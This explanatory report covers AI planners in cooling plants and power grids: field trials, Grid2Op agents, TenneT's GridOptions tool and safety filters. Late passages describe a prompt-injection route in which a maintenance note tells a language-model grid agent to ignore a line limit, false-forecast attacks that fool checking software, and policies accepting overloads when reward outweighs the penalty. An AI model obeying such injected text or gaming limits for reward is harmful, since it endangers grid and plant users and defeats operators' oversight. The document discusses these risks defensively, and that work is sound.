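Suppose the water supplied to the building must stay at or below 45°F. For candidate A, five networks predict a peak of 44.0°F and five predict 45.2°F. The average, 44.6°F, is within the limit, but adding the standard deviation of 0.6°F gives 45.2°F, which exceeds it. The program discards A, even though it would use the least energy.

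| Candidate | Peak temperature, average (°F) | Spread (°F) | Sum (°F) | Kept? | Power, average (kW) | Spread (kW) | Sum (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6 | 0.6 | 45.2 | No | 400 | 10 | – |
| B | 44.7 | 0.2 | 44.9 | Yes | 412 | 18 | 430 |
| C | 44.1 | 0.3 | 44.4 | Yes | 418 | 6 | 424 |
| D | 43.5 | 0.2 | 43.7 | Yes | 440 | 5 | 445 |

The program then also adds the spread to the predicted power and picks the candidate with the lowest sum. It picks C, although B has the lower average, because the networks' predictions for C are closer together. In 5 percent of steps, the program instead explores by subtracting the spread from the predicted power and choosing at random, with lower results more likely to be chosen. B is then the most likely choice. Exploring produces data about actions with uncertain predictions, but only among candidates that have passed the filter.

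A multiplier of 1 is fairly permissive. If the spread matched the true size of the prediction errors, and the errors followed a bell curve, a candidate right at the edge of the filter would break the limit about 16 percent of the time. A multiplier of 3 would reduce that to about 0.1 percent. It would also eliminate B and leave C exactly on the limit. Luo and colleagues could accept the lower figure because the facility managers tolerated small violations of the limits on state, and the building management system ran its own checks on every command. (Safety filters elsewhere come with stronger guarantees.)

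The engineers wrote rules by hand to choose the number of chillers and left the other decisions to the learned program, so the planner itself had two layers. They used rules for this choice because a chiller was not to start or stop more than once every two hours. Choosing the number therefore meant planning two hours ahead, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

### When the predictions are good and the planner is not

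The filter's margin comes from how much the networks disagree, but ten networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.

Early versions of the model had a flaw that could easily have gone undetected by checking the spread in the networks' predictions. The ordinary rules had run the plant for months while barely varying many settings, so the historical data contained little information about what other settings would do. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's load, without using the actions. Their predictions were accurate by the usual measures, but the model was useless for planning, which requires comparing the effects of 100,000 actions in the same weather.

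Luo and colleagues exposed the problem by taking a recorded situation, changing one setting, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. For example, they raised a chiller's setpoint by half a degree and checked the change in predicted energy use. They assembled a few dozen such relationships, and a model's combined score on them became the main criterion for deploying it. To improve the score, they gave each group of predictions only its most relevant inputs. They also trained on data from the AI's own operation and discarded the records from the ordinary rules, which contained about ten times as much data. Engineers' expectations about cause and effect therefore determined which model ran the plant, a form of human authority that isn't visible in a control room.

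In some periods, one chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main thermometer in the supply pipe, which was used for the 45°F limit. The planner learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which produced supply water at 45°F. This saved energy and broke no limit. But if a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same command would produce water at 47°F until the planner adjusted. Luo and colleagues observed abrupt recalibrations of this kind. They retrained the networks every day, which helps, though a day of new data is only about 300 examples.

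### What the Trane trials measured

One site was a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted about three months. To make the alternate days comparable, the analysts dropped the first two hours after each handover, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Energy use under AI control was about 9 percent lower at the university and 13 percent lower at the other site.

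These numbers are smaller than Google's but more convincing, because both controllers had much the same weather and equipment. The comparison may understate the benefit for a typical building, since engineers had tuned the ordinary rules while preparing the sites. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder to supply colder water to the chillers, which then needed less power. The ordinary rules set a fixed temperature for that water.

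The savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, probably because equipment near its maximum capacity leaves a planner few choices. The AI stayed within the limits on state about as often as the ordinary rules did. Both sometimes violated them, partly because some limits were too tight for any controller to meet.

The ordinary rules controlled the plant until the building's operator switched control to the AI. The plant reverted to the rules automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either the developers or Trane could also disable the AI if they were uncomfortable with its choices, and someone at Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

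### A year in a Chinese data centre

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China between January and December 2024. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from existing records, without trying actions on the plant during training. The records covered a narrow range of actions, as at the Trane sites. Zhan and colleagues tried to compensate by building physical structure into the model, including which cooling units affect which sensors, and by requiring its predictions to be consistent when run backwards in time.

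The policy also acted at a lower level of the control hierarchy than Google's or Trane's. Each room had 10 or 11 air-cooling units, and a PID controller on each normally adjusted its fan speed and cold-water valve. The learned policy replaced these PID loops on the units it ran, setting the fans and valves directly based on about 80 measurements taken every few minutes, so it was not quite a case of AI setting targets for ordinary controllers. Its training reward balanced a penalty for exceeding temperature limits against energy use, whereas Luo and colleagues' filter removed candidates outright.

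The data centre's operator first let the policy run only 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and then all 11 after the earlier stages had worked. Expanding in stages is a sensible way to limit the damage from a bad policy, since the remaining units stay under their old controllers.

Over more than 2,000 hours, Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21 percent and no violations of safety or operating limits. The savings are reductions in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers'. In one room, the units drew about 24.5 kilowatts under PID control and about 20 under the policy, while the servers drew around 550. The ratio excludes the chillers that supply the cold water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the valves a little wider, which shifts some of the work to the chillers, so the saving for the whole plant was probably somewhat smaller.

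In the longest comparison, the policy ran for 14 days and the PID controllers ran for the next 14. This is weaker evidence than daily alternation would give, but the policy used less energy at every level of server load. On a small test rig with 22 servers, where a violation would do little harm, some rival learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm, so low energy use alone is weak evidence that a policy is fit to run a plant.

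### Why a clean trial says little about rare failures

Two thousand hours without a violation is only 83 days of operation. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found that 47 percent of operators' organisations had suffered an impactful outage in the past three years. If outages arrive at a steady rate, each organisation has one roughly every five years. A data centre with ordinary controls would then have about a 95 percent chance of running for 2,000 hours without an outage. With a planner that made outages ten times as frequent, the chance would still be about 62 percent, so a clean trial can't distinguish the two with any confidence.

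The calculation is rough and, if anything, overstates the chance that the trials would encounter a cooling failure. Power faults caused more than half of the outages in the survey, and some organisations run many sites, so cooling failures at any one site are rarer still. In the Trane trials, the AI had control for about 45 days at each site.

Longer trials would help less than one might expect, because the planner keeps changing. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs daily, so the version running on day 41 was not exactly the one that had behaved well for the previous 40 days. Their trials also ran mostly in the mild seasons. A bad setpoint would do the most harm during a heatwave combined with a chiller breakdown, which is the situation with the least data. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, notes that learned controllers have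 performed worse in real plants when conditions shifted.

When a planner misbehaved, the automatic checks or a person could return control to the ordinary rules. That is how it should work, but it means that a clean record results from the planner, the limits, the checks and the people together. It doesn't show how the planner would perform in a plant with weaker checks or nobody watching.

### Where the practice stands in 2026

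Closed-loop cooling has spread beyond Google, though most of the evidence now comes from companies describing their own projects. NTT DATA reports a live pilot at a data centre in Bonn, where software from the company etalytics adjusts setpoints using a model that combines physics with operating data. The chillers used 19.1 percent less energy in the first few months. The plant does not use the software's setpoints if staff have put it in manual mode, if communication fails, or if a value falls outside the defined range. Staff in the control centre can return to conventional control whenever a fault occurs. The software runs on a server inside the building, unlike Google's planner.

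Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) describes AI controls at several of the company's data centres and reports a saving of 900 megawatt-hours a year at one in Frankfurt, an average of about 100 kilowatts. Equinix was still evaluating a wider rollout in May. In June, FLUIX AI (2026) announced that its software had directly controlled the cooling of a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, for several months, within bounds set by the operators and without breaching the site's service commitments. The announced energy saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day was modelled. Siemens advertises average cooling savings of 40 percent across more than 500 installations. This suggests that the technology is no longer confined to pilots, but it is a sales claim rather than a trial result.

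The percentage savings reported for these systems are not a sound basis for ranking them. NTT DATA counted chiller energy, Zhan and colleagues counted the air units, and Luo and colleagues counted the whole chiller plant. *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* reports savings of 15 to 25 percent, based partly on a simulation. Uptime Institute warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve.

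Data-centre suppliers are more enthusiastic about AI than the operators who buy from them. Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026) found that 37 percent of suppliers offer AI features and another 25 percent are developing them, with cooling among the most common uses. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, 71 percent of operators would trust a suitably trained AI to analyse sensor data and alarms, but only 31 percent would let it set values such as cooling setpoints within predefined ranges, down from 35 percent in 2025. Only 16 percent would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, up from 14 percent. Respondents were saying what they would permit, not what they have installed, and the survey did not specify the type of AI. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many were judging by reports of chatbot errors, since few have used software built for this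 purpose. Operators who have used it tend to keep the results to themselves for fear of helping competitors, and the shortage of public case studies is slowing adoption.

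## How much grid planning has AI taken over?

AI has taken over much less planning on power grids than in cooling plants. Learned planners have run chillers in closed loop for years, but nearly all those built for high-voltage grids have worked only in simulators. One prominent planning tool has reached a control room at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, but it only gives advice, and it finds its plans by ordinary search and optimisation, without machine learning. Planning agents built on language models are newer and have less evidence behind them.

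Much of this work tackles the same problem, which is how to connect the lines so that none of them overloads.

### Rerouting power with switches

Operators can steer power by changing the network it flows through, which is called topology control. The simplest way is to switch off a line, which pushes its power onto other paths. Operators can also rearrange a substation, the junction where lines, generators and customers meet. A typical substation has two long metal conductors called busbars, and each line or generator connects to one of them. While a switch called a busbar coupler joins the two busbars, the substation acts as a single junction. Opening the coupler can split the substation into two junctions, so power takes different routes.

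The usual alternative to switching is redispatch, which means paying some generators to produce less and others to produce more. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) describes a network with three junctions where the cheapest permissible schedule has two generators producing 100 megawatts each, at a total cost of $15,000 an hour. Splitting one substation lets the cheaper generator supply all 200 megawatts, for $10,000 an hour. The switches are already installed, and circuit breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. Engineers proposed the idea in 1980, but operators still make little use of it, largely because there are so many switching combinations to consider.

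De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, give a formula for a single substation. If it has *n* connections, of which *m* are generators or customers, the number of distinct arrangements is

2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1)

Each of a substation's n connections can go on either of two busbars, and swapping the busbars changes nothing, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrangements. The count then excludes those that leave a generator or customer on a busbar with no line. A substation with four lines, one generator and one town has six connections, which gives 32 − 3 = 29 arrangements. In 16 of these, a busbar depends on a single line, so one lightning strike could cut it off. Excluding them leaves 13.

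Because the choices at different substations multiply, ten such substations with 13 settings each have 13¹⁰ possible layouts, or about 138 billion. An operator who rearranges one substation at a time has only 130 settings to choose from. On a standard test grid with 14 substations, de Mol and colleagues count 390 billion layouts, or 330,000 if no busbar may depend on a single line.

Operators also want every line to stay within its limit after the failure of any one element, a standard called N-1. Each candidate layout therefore needs a separate calculation for each possible failure. The best layout at eight in the morning may also be a bad one by noon, when solar parks reach full output.

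### The Grid2Op simulator

The French grid operator, RTE, developed an open-source simulator called Grid2Op for testing control programs on problems like this. In 2019, RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Each step in the simulator usually represents five minutes. The competing program, or agent, receives the load on every line, the output of each generator, the demand and the current layout. It then chooses an action or does nothing, and the simulator calculates the new flows.

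*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) describes the overload rules. A line that exceeds 150 percent of its rating disconnects at once and can return after 50 minutes. If the agent doesn't fix a smaller overload within ten minutes, the line disconnects for the rest of the scenario, so one missed overload can start a cascade. The agent can rearrange only one substation per step and must then wait 15 minutes before changing that substation again. The scenario ends in failure if any demand goes unserved, a generator is disconnected, the grid splits into separate islands, or the power-flow equations have no solution.

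The agents in these experiments could only rearrange substations. A real operator could also redispatch generators or call a neighbouring operator, so a failed scenario does not mean that a real grid would have blacked out.

Competition winners rarely relied on learning alone. In the winning entry of one 2020 competition, a learned policy chose a target layout and a fixed rule chose the order in which to rearrange the substations, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2023). The agent tended to settle on one good layout and keep it even when conditions changed. De Mol and colleagues report that an expert system built on knowledge of power engineering came second in 2021. Most of the top entries also cut the list of available actions to about 1.5 percent of its full length before training.

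In 2023 Manczak and colleagues wrote that even the best agents failed more than 30 percent of the competition's test scenarios. That figure describes the contests of the early 2020s, so it doesn't show what an agent could do now. Han and colleagues repeated in 2026 that such agents fail in a significant fraction of scenarios, but they cite a 2022 paper, so their claim isn't evidence of current performance either.

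### One decision in three steps

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task among several policies so that each has fewer options to explore. Manczak and colleagues divided topology control into three levels. The top level is a rule that takes no action while the most heavily loaded line is below 95 percent of its limit. Above that threshold, one policy picks one of seven substations, and a second picks its configuration. The second policy has between 3 and 26 options, compared with 106 for a policy that considers every substation at once.

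These levels split up a single decision within one five-minute step, whereas the layers of a cooling plant work at different speeds. In every version, a hand-written rule still determined whether to act at all.

The policies earned a reward for spare capacity, averaged over all lines. Each line scores 1 − ρ², where ρ is its load as a fraction of its limit, or 0 if the load exceeds the limit. A line at half its limit scores 0.75, a line at 90 percent scores 0.19, and a line at either 101 or 149 percent scores 0.

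The test grid had 14 substations and 20 lines. Manczak and colleagues kept 200 of 1,000 four-week scenarios for testing. They ran an easy version with no unplanned outages and a harder one in which a line failed twice a day, for four hours each time. Only five lines could fail, because other failures would have made the grid impossible to run. They compared two learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic), with a "greedy" program that learns nothing. It simulates all 106 actions one step ahead and picks the one that most reduces the highest line loading.

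| How the agent chooses | Days survived out of 28, no outages | Scenarios failed out of 200, no outages | Days survived out of 28, with outages | Scenarios failed out of 200, with outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies, for substation and configuration (PPO) | 26.8 | 20 | 17.8 | 132 |
| Policy picks substation, simulation picks configuration (PPO) | 28.0 | 0 | 14.1 | 156 |
| Policy picks substation, simulation picks configuration (SAC) | 27.2 | 15 | 8.4 | 195 |
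| One policy for everything (PPO) | 27.0 | 15 | 12.8 | 174 |
| One policy for everything (SAC) | 26.1 | 27 | 14.9 | 152 |
| Greedy simulation | 26.6 | 23 | 3.2 | 200 |

Without outages, looking five minutes ahead is nearly enough. The greedy program completed 177 of the 200 scenarios, and the PPO agent that learned only the choice of substation completed all of them. With outages, the greedy program failed in every scenario, after three days on average. It cannot choose a layout that looks slightly worse now but would better withstand a failure hours later. The agent with two learned policies did best, although it still failed in about two-thirds of the scenarios.

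That agent's result also depended on luck in training. Manczak and colleagues trained it from twelve random starting points, and the runs split into a good group and a poor one. The table shows the run that did best on a separate set of scenarios. One likely reason for the split is that both policies receive the same reward. If the first picks a substation where no configuration can prevent a collapse, the second gets the same penalty whatever configuration it chooses.

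The reward was a poor indicator of danger. With outages, the agent that lasted 18 days averaged less than half a percent more reward per step than the greedy program, which lasted three days. Manczak and colleagues concluded that the reward needed improvement, perhaps by including how well a layout would withstand the loss of a line.

### Letting the substations propose

In Manczak and colleagues' design, the first policy has to choose a substation before the second works out what to do there. De Mol and colleagues reversed the order. A separate agent for each substation proposes a change, then a coordinator compares the proposals and picks one. The coordinator therefore has a much smaller problem to solve than the whole, which is what Mesarović wanted from a coordinator in 1969.

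On a simulated 14-substation grid with outages, the best version, in which both the coordinator and the substation agents learned, lasted an average of 1,122 steps (about four days) out of 8,064. A single learned agent lasted 517 steps, the greedy program 622, and a program that never acted 350. Results varied widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 1,034 steps for the best version.

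It's less clear which kind of coordinated agent is better. Without outages, a learned coordinator did best when it chose among proposals found by simulation, surviving 7,854 steps. With outages, this combination also looked best during training but came second in the final test. Simulating every action took so long that de Mol and colleagues finished only two of the combination's ten training runs. Letting a fixed rule choose among learned proposals worked badly. On the 14-substation grid without outages, one such combination survived 1,534 steps, almost exactly as long as the program that did nothing.

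The four-day result is hard to compare with the 2023 agent's 18 days because the two teams used different versions of the grid, different sets of allowed actions and different outages. The greedy program, which involves no training, also did worse in the 2025 tests. De Mol and colleagues' agents also had help from hand-written rules, which reconnected lines automatically and, between 3 and 6 a.m., returned the grid to its original layout if a simulation predicted that every line would stay below 90 percent.

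The two experiments show that dividing the decision can help, and that good performance in undisturbed conditions is a poor predictor of performance after a failure. They do not show that these agents could run a real grid. The advantage of dividing the decision still has to be tested on larger grids; van der Sar and colleagues' earlier multi-agent experiments used a grid with only five substations.

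### Learned planners and faster calculators

By 2026 researchers had tried many other designs. Han and colleagues' review includes graph neural networks, which mirror the grid's connections, and imitation learning, which trains a network to copy a slower program's choices. Some methods use learning for only part of the task. Pham and Li (2024), for example, trained a network to predict a good layout before a conventional optimiser starts work. A bad prediction then mostly wastes time or money, because the optimiser still has to respect the line limits.

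The main argument for learning is speed, since a trained network can choose an action without simulating thousands of alternatives. But simulation is getting faster too. Han and colleagues cite work by Westerbeck and colleagues (2025) that used graphics processors to speed up the necessary flow calculations by several orders of magnitude. If a computer can test every relevant layout in the time available, a learned policy is less useful. It could still help when operators need a sequence of actions within minutes, or when there are too many layouts to test even on fast hardware.

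NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, found that trials of topology optimisation were promising but still confined to test environments or limited control-room support. Some of the obstacles it identified have little to do with AI. The user interfaces are underdeveloped, and the tools don't connect to the energy management and SCADA systems that operators already use. NESO considers the simplified flow calculations fast enough for managing overheated lines, but it considers the fuller calculations, which also cover voltage, too slow for planning within the day or a day ahead.

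### TenneT's menu of plans

TenneT's GridOptions tool offers operators a choice of plans for the next day. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the tool's first version, which covers nine controllable substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Land there is relatively cheap, so developers want to connect many solar parks, and operators face unfamiliar flow patterns. Each evening, operators check the grid's security for the next day, and they can wait about an hour for advice.

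The full method has five steps. First, the program calculates the flows for every relevant layout and hour, both with all equipment working and after each single failure. It considers layouts with up to three open couplers and uses the DC approximation, a simplified linear model that ignores losses and differences in voltage. Second, it discards layouts that break a limit and keeps those that remain usable for the most consecutive hours.

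Third, the program assembles the remaining layouts into plans for the whole day. It treats each layout at each hour as a point in a graph and gives every move from one hour to the next a score that combines line loading, switching and other objectives. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route through the day with the lowest total score. Because the result depends on how the objectives are weighted, the program repeats the search with many randomly chosen sets of weights.

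A three-hour example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the grid starts in layout A. The highest line loading in each hour would be 80, 99 and 85 percent in layout A, and 86, 88 and 87 percent in layout B. A plan's score is the sum of its three loadings plus a penalty for each switch, and a lower score is better.

| Plan | Switches | Cost if a switch costs 1 | Cost if a switch costs 5 | Cost if a switch costs 15 |
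|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0 | 264 | **264** | **264** |
| A, B, B | 1 | 256 | **260** | 270 |
| A, B, A | 2 | **255** | 263 | 283 |

With a switching penalty of 1, the program switches to B for the middle hour and then back. With a penalty of 5, it switches to B and stays there. With a penalty of 15, it never switches and leaves a line at 99 percent. Each answer is valid under a different view of how much spare capacity is worth the trouble of switching, and GridOptions leaves that judgment to the operator.

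Fourth, the program groups similar plans and selects 20 to 30 that do well on different objectives and use different substations. Fifth, the commercial software that TenneT already uses recalculates the flows for these plans with a full model. The operator then sees the plans in rows on a screen. For every hour, the screen shows the highest loading in normal operation, the highest loading after the worst single failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Values that exceed warning thresholds appear in yellow or red.

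Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call this approach evaluative AI in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. The tool provides evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They argue that this draws on the operator's expertise and reduces both excessive trust and excessive distrust. The argument is plausible but needs testing on operators at work, since a person can also pick the first option listed out of habit.

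### What operators got in practice

In the first control-room version, TenneT gave operators only a fixed shortlist of plans, because running the whole search every day took too long and operators would have had to study new, unfamiliar plans each evening before they could safely use one. Every day the software recalculates the flows for these plans using the new forecast. Engineers search for better plans offline, using historical days, and discuss them with the operators before updating the list, perhaps once a month.

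So the operators' capacity to understand new plans limited the tool as much as computing time did. The shortlist also moves part of the decision from the evening shift to a monthly review. The operator on duty still chooses, but only from plans that passed the review. The facility managers in the cooling trials had similar influence when they wrote the operating limits.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. In one example, rearranging two substations in the morning removed the predicted overloads in every hour but one. They also found the plans better than the ones operators often consider. They left a detailed analysis of many congested days for a later article, and they did not report how often operators followed a plan or how much redispatch following one saved.

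*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes GridOptions as working in an "assistance mode", in which information flows only from the tool to the person. Operators make the final decision, "pressing the button" themselves. For cooling plants, this arrangement is called advisory mode. Even for a routine switching operation, operators must coordinate with people on site, because maintenance staff may be working nearby.

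Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. Whether it is depends on what counts as AI, because the tool isn't a learned predictor, a learned policy or a language model. The 2024 description mentions machine learning only as a possible way to speed up later versions. Han and colleagues also mention a forerunner, a security package described in 1990 that used switching as a control measure within a large utility's real-time system.

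Most of the published evidence on GridOptions comes from people connected with TenneT. Viebahn works there, co-wrote both the tool's description and Leyli-abadi and colleagues' paper, and was Koster's company mentor. Their accounts may still be accurate, but an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

### Every good plan for one day

GridOptions samples the weights at random, so it could miss good options. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds every worthwhile trade-off within set bounds, and tests it offline on TenneT data.

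They judged each plan by four numbers: the highest line loading after any single failure, the largest number of extra busbars created by opening couplers, the number of times the layout changes, and the hours spent outside the normal layout. The menu is the Pareto front, the set of plans for which no other plan is at least as good on all four numbers and better on at least one.

The search is feasible because operators want few layout changes. The data contained at least 19,590 possible layouts for each hour, which makes about 10¹⁰⁶ plans for a day, but a plan with few changes consists of a few long blocks of hours. With at most five changes, there are only 44,552 ways to divide 24 hours into blocks. For each block, the program can look up the layout with the lowest peak loading, and the choice in one block doesn't affect the loading in another.

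Once the flow calculations were done, the program took less than three minutes to produce the full set of options for one very congested day. It found about 164 million optimal plans, but many had identical scores, so there were 83 distinct trade-offs. In the normal layout, the worst failure in each hour of the day would have pushed the grid to or above its limit, with a peak of 144 percent. The best plan reduced the highest loading to about 80 percent. It changed the layout five times and never used the normal one.

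Groeneveld and colleagues compared the exact method with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising plans. They tailored the algorithm to the problem and gave it 30 minutes per run. Its best configuration found 9 of the 83 trade-offs, and all of its plans left an overload. The exact method found plans without overloads, even with a single change of layout. An operator who had only the evolutionary algorithm's list might have concluded that switching couldn't solve the problem and paid for redispatch.

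This is a warning that any planner that searches only part of the space, including a learned one, can produce a list that looks varied and sensible but leaves out the plan that matters. But the test covered only one day and treated the forecast as exact. It also used the DC approximation, so a plan that looks safe could still cause voltage problems. The method also requires substantial flow calculations before the search. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest training a neural network to imitate the exact method, which would provide reliable training examples and a clear standard for judging the network. They did not compare their method directly with GridOptions.

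### Could a language model do the planning?

A language-model agent could take a request in ordinary words, such as "keep tomorrow's lines below 95 percent with as little switching as possible", and turn it into calls to a grid simulator and an optimiser. Such an agent is attractive because it could add new conditions on request, such as avoiding a substation where a crew is working, whereas a fixed program might need new code.

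The risk is that a language-model agent will mistranslate a request. "Below 95 percent" could refer to normal operation or to the hours after a failure. "As little switching as possible" could mean the fewest changes of layout or the fewest couplers moved. Groeneveld and colleagues' method minimises the first and can't handle the second without a redesign. If the agent picks the wrong meaning, the optimiser will correctly solve the wrong problem, and a later check of the line limits may not reveal the mistake. In GridOptions, engineers and operators settled such questions in advance, but the agent would have to decide them for each request unless it asked what was meant.

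Language models have barely begun to appear in published work on topology control. Han and colleagues' review of learning-based methods for transmission grids includes only one example, by Zhang and colleagues (2026). In that work, a reinforcement-learning agent learns to choose switching actions, and the language model has a secondary role, using engineering knowledge to revise steps that seem unsafe or poor. This is a narrower job than turning an operator's goal into a complete plan, and success at one wouldn't establish success at the other.

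One objection to language-model planners is that the same request can lead to different tool calls on different runs, and small errors add up over a long task. If an agent needs ten calls and gets each one right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right only about 60 percent of the time. Defenders can reply that software often rejects a bad call with an error message, and the agent can try again. If it corrects four out of five errors, the success rate rises to about 90 percent. The remaining errors are those that trigger no error message, such as running a valid simulation for the wrong day.

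On Groeneveld and colleagues' congested day, about 164 million plans were optimal, so two runs of an agent could produce different plans and both be right. But operators at TenneT needed time to understand each unfamiliar plan. An agent that offered a different good plan every evening would recreate the problem that led TenneT to use a fixed shortlist.

Language models are too slow for the fast layers, such as the governors, but not for planning. In Grid2Op, an agent has ten minutes to fix a moderate overload, and twelve tool calls at 30 seconds each would take six of them. Those six minutes would hardly matter for planning on the evening before, when TenneT's operators can wait about an hour.

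Manipulated inputs are harder to dismiss. A language model reads both instructions and data as text, so someone who can write a maintenance note that the agent will read could tell it to ignore a line limit. Developers can reduce the danger by giving the agent read-only tools and by checking the limits with separate software that no wording can change. These protections work less well against false data. If an attacker lowers the demand forecast, and both the agent and the checking software use that forecast, a dangerous plan will pass.

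One possible check is a digital twin, a simulation of the plant that is updated with live measurements. Suppose a data centre's cooling agent proposes to stop a chiller while its computing agent proposes to move more work into the same hall. Each action would be safe alone, but together they would overheat the servers. If the design requires the twin to validate every joint action, the twin would simulate both changes together, the control software would block them, and an operator would settle the conflict.

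This keeps people out of routine decisions and brings them in when the agents' plans conflict. It depends on how often conflicts arise and on the twin being accurate in unusual conditions, where it has the least data. With one joint action every five minutes, a conflict rate of 1 percent would give the operator about three cases a day. A rate of 20 percent would give nearly 60, and the operator would have good reason to ask for conflicts to be settled automatically, much as Google's operators asked for automation when they tired of carrying out recommendations by hand.

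## What stops a bad command from reaching the equipment?

Engineers can put several safeguards between a planner and the equipment, including a digital twin that checks joint actions. The simplest need almost no information about the plant but guarantee very little. Stronger guarantees depend on a good model, correct measurements or a trustworthy substitute for the planner, and they fail when any of these is missing.

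### Fixed limits on commands

The first check compares each command with fixed bounds. If a planner requests water at 35°F and the lowest permitted setpoint is 40°F, the control program can refuse the request or send 40 instead. Engineers call the second option clamping. For a command *u* with lower bound *a* and upper bound *b*, the clamped command is

max(*a*, min(*b*, *u*))

Clamping needs only the command and its upper and lower bounds, so it works even if every sensor in the plant has failed. But it guarantees only that each command lies within its bounds, so it can't stop two permitted commands from doing harm together, such as one that opens a tank's inlet and another that shuts its outlet.

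Limits on state are harder to enforce, in both grids and cooling plants. Developers often subtract points for violations during training. But if an overload loses 10 points and the action that causes it gains 11, a policy trained to maximise points will take that action. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu et al., 2024) points out that penalties can encourage a policy to respect a limit but can't guarantee that it will. Guaranteeing it requires checking each action before it takes effect.

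### Looking one step ahead

A safety filter makes that check. According to *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022), it changes unsafe commands as little as it can while keeping the plant in a safe set of states. The simplest version for a grid simulates the proposed action and checks the most heavily loaded line. If *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *f* the simulator and ρ_ℓ the load on line ℓ as a fraction of its limit, the filter accepts the action only if

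max_ℓ ρ_ℓ(*f*(*s*, *a*)) ≤ ρ_max

With ρ_max set to 1, the filter accepts an action that loads three lines to 70, 85 and 97 percent but rejects one that loads them to 60, 65 and 102 percent, even though the second has a lower average. If the filter has the correct current state and an accurate simulator, and nothing unexpected happens, an action that passes will leave no line overloaded at the end of the step.

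A filter that checks only the next step can approve a command that makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a tank holds 90 cubic metres of water and must never hold more than 100. Water flows in at 4 cubic metres per minute and none flows out. The valve moves slowly to avoid pressure surges, so the inflow can change by at most 1 cubic metre per minute from one minute to the next. The planner asks to open the valve further, raising the inflow to 5. After one minute the tank will hold 95 cubic metres, so a filter that looks one minute ahead approves the command. But even if the controller then closes the valve as fast as it can, another 4 cubic metres arrive in the second minute and 3 in the third, bringing the total to 102.

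Holding the inflow at 4 for the first minute would have been barely safe. The tank would then hold 94, and another 3, 2 and 1 would flow in as the valve closed, bringing the total to 100. A filter that predicts one minute ahead calculates a level of 95 or 94 and accepts either.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines a state as safe if the controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. A state can therefore be within every limit and still be unsafe. The paper's example is a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

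A longer lookahead is one remedy. A three-minute simulation of the tank, with the valve closing after the first minute, would reveal the mistake. On a grid with 130 possible changes per step, as in the earlier example with ten substations, a full search three steps ahead would cover about 2.2 million sequences, not counting line failures. A filter can avoid this search by simulating one fixed recovery manoeuvre, such as closing the valve.

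The other remedy is to work out the safe states in advance. If the inflow is *q* (a whole number), closing the valve lets in another *q*(*q* − 1)/2 cubic metres. A tank holding *V* cubic metres is therefore safe if

*V* + *q*(*q* − 1)/2 ≤ 100

Opening the valve leads to 95 + 10 = 105, and holding it leads to 94 + 6 = 100. A filter that tests this condition instead of *V* ≤ 100 needs to predict only one minute ahead.

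Both remedies have drawbacks. Long simulations are more sensitive to noise. For complicated systems, the safe set may be impossible to compute, or the computed set may be much smaller than the real one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a compromise in which engineers compute a small safe set beforehand and the filter simulates a recovery manoeuvre that must end inside it.

### A barrier for a water tank

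A control barrier function makes a filter tighten gradually as the plant approaches a limit. It is a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every command to satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −κ(*h*)

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, *h* may fall quickly. On the edge, it may not fall at all. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the planner requested.

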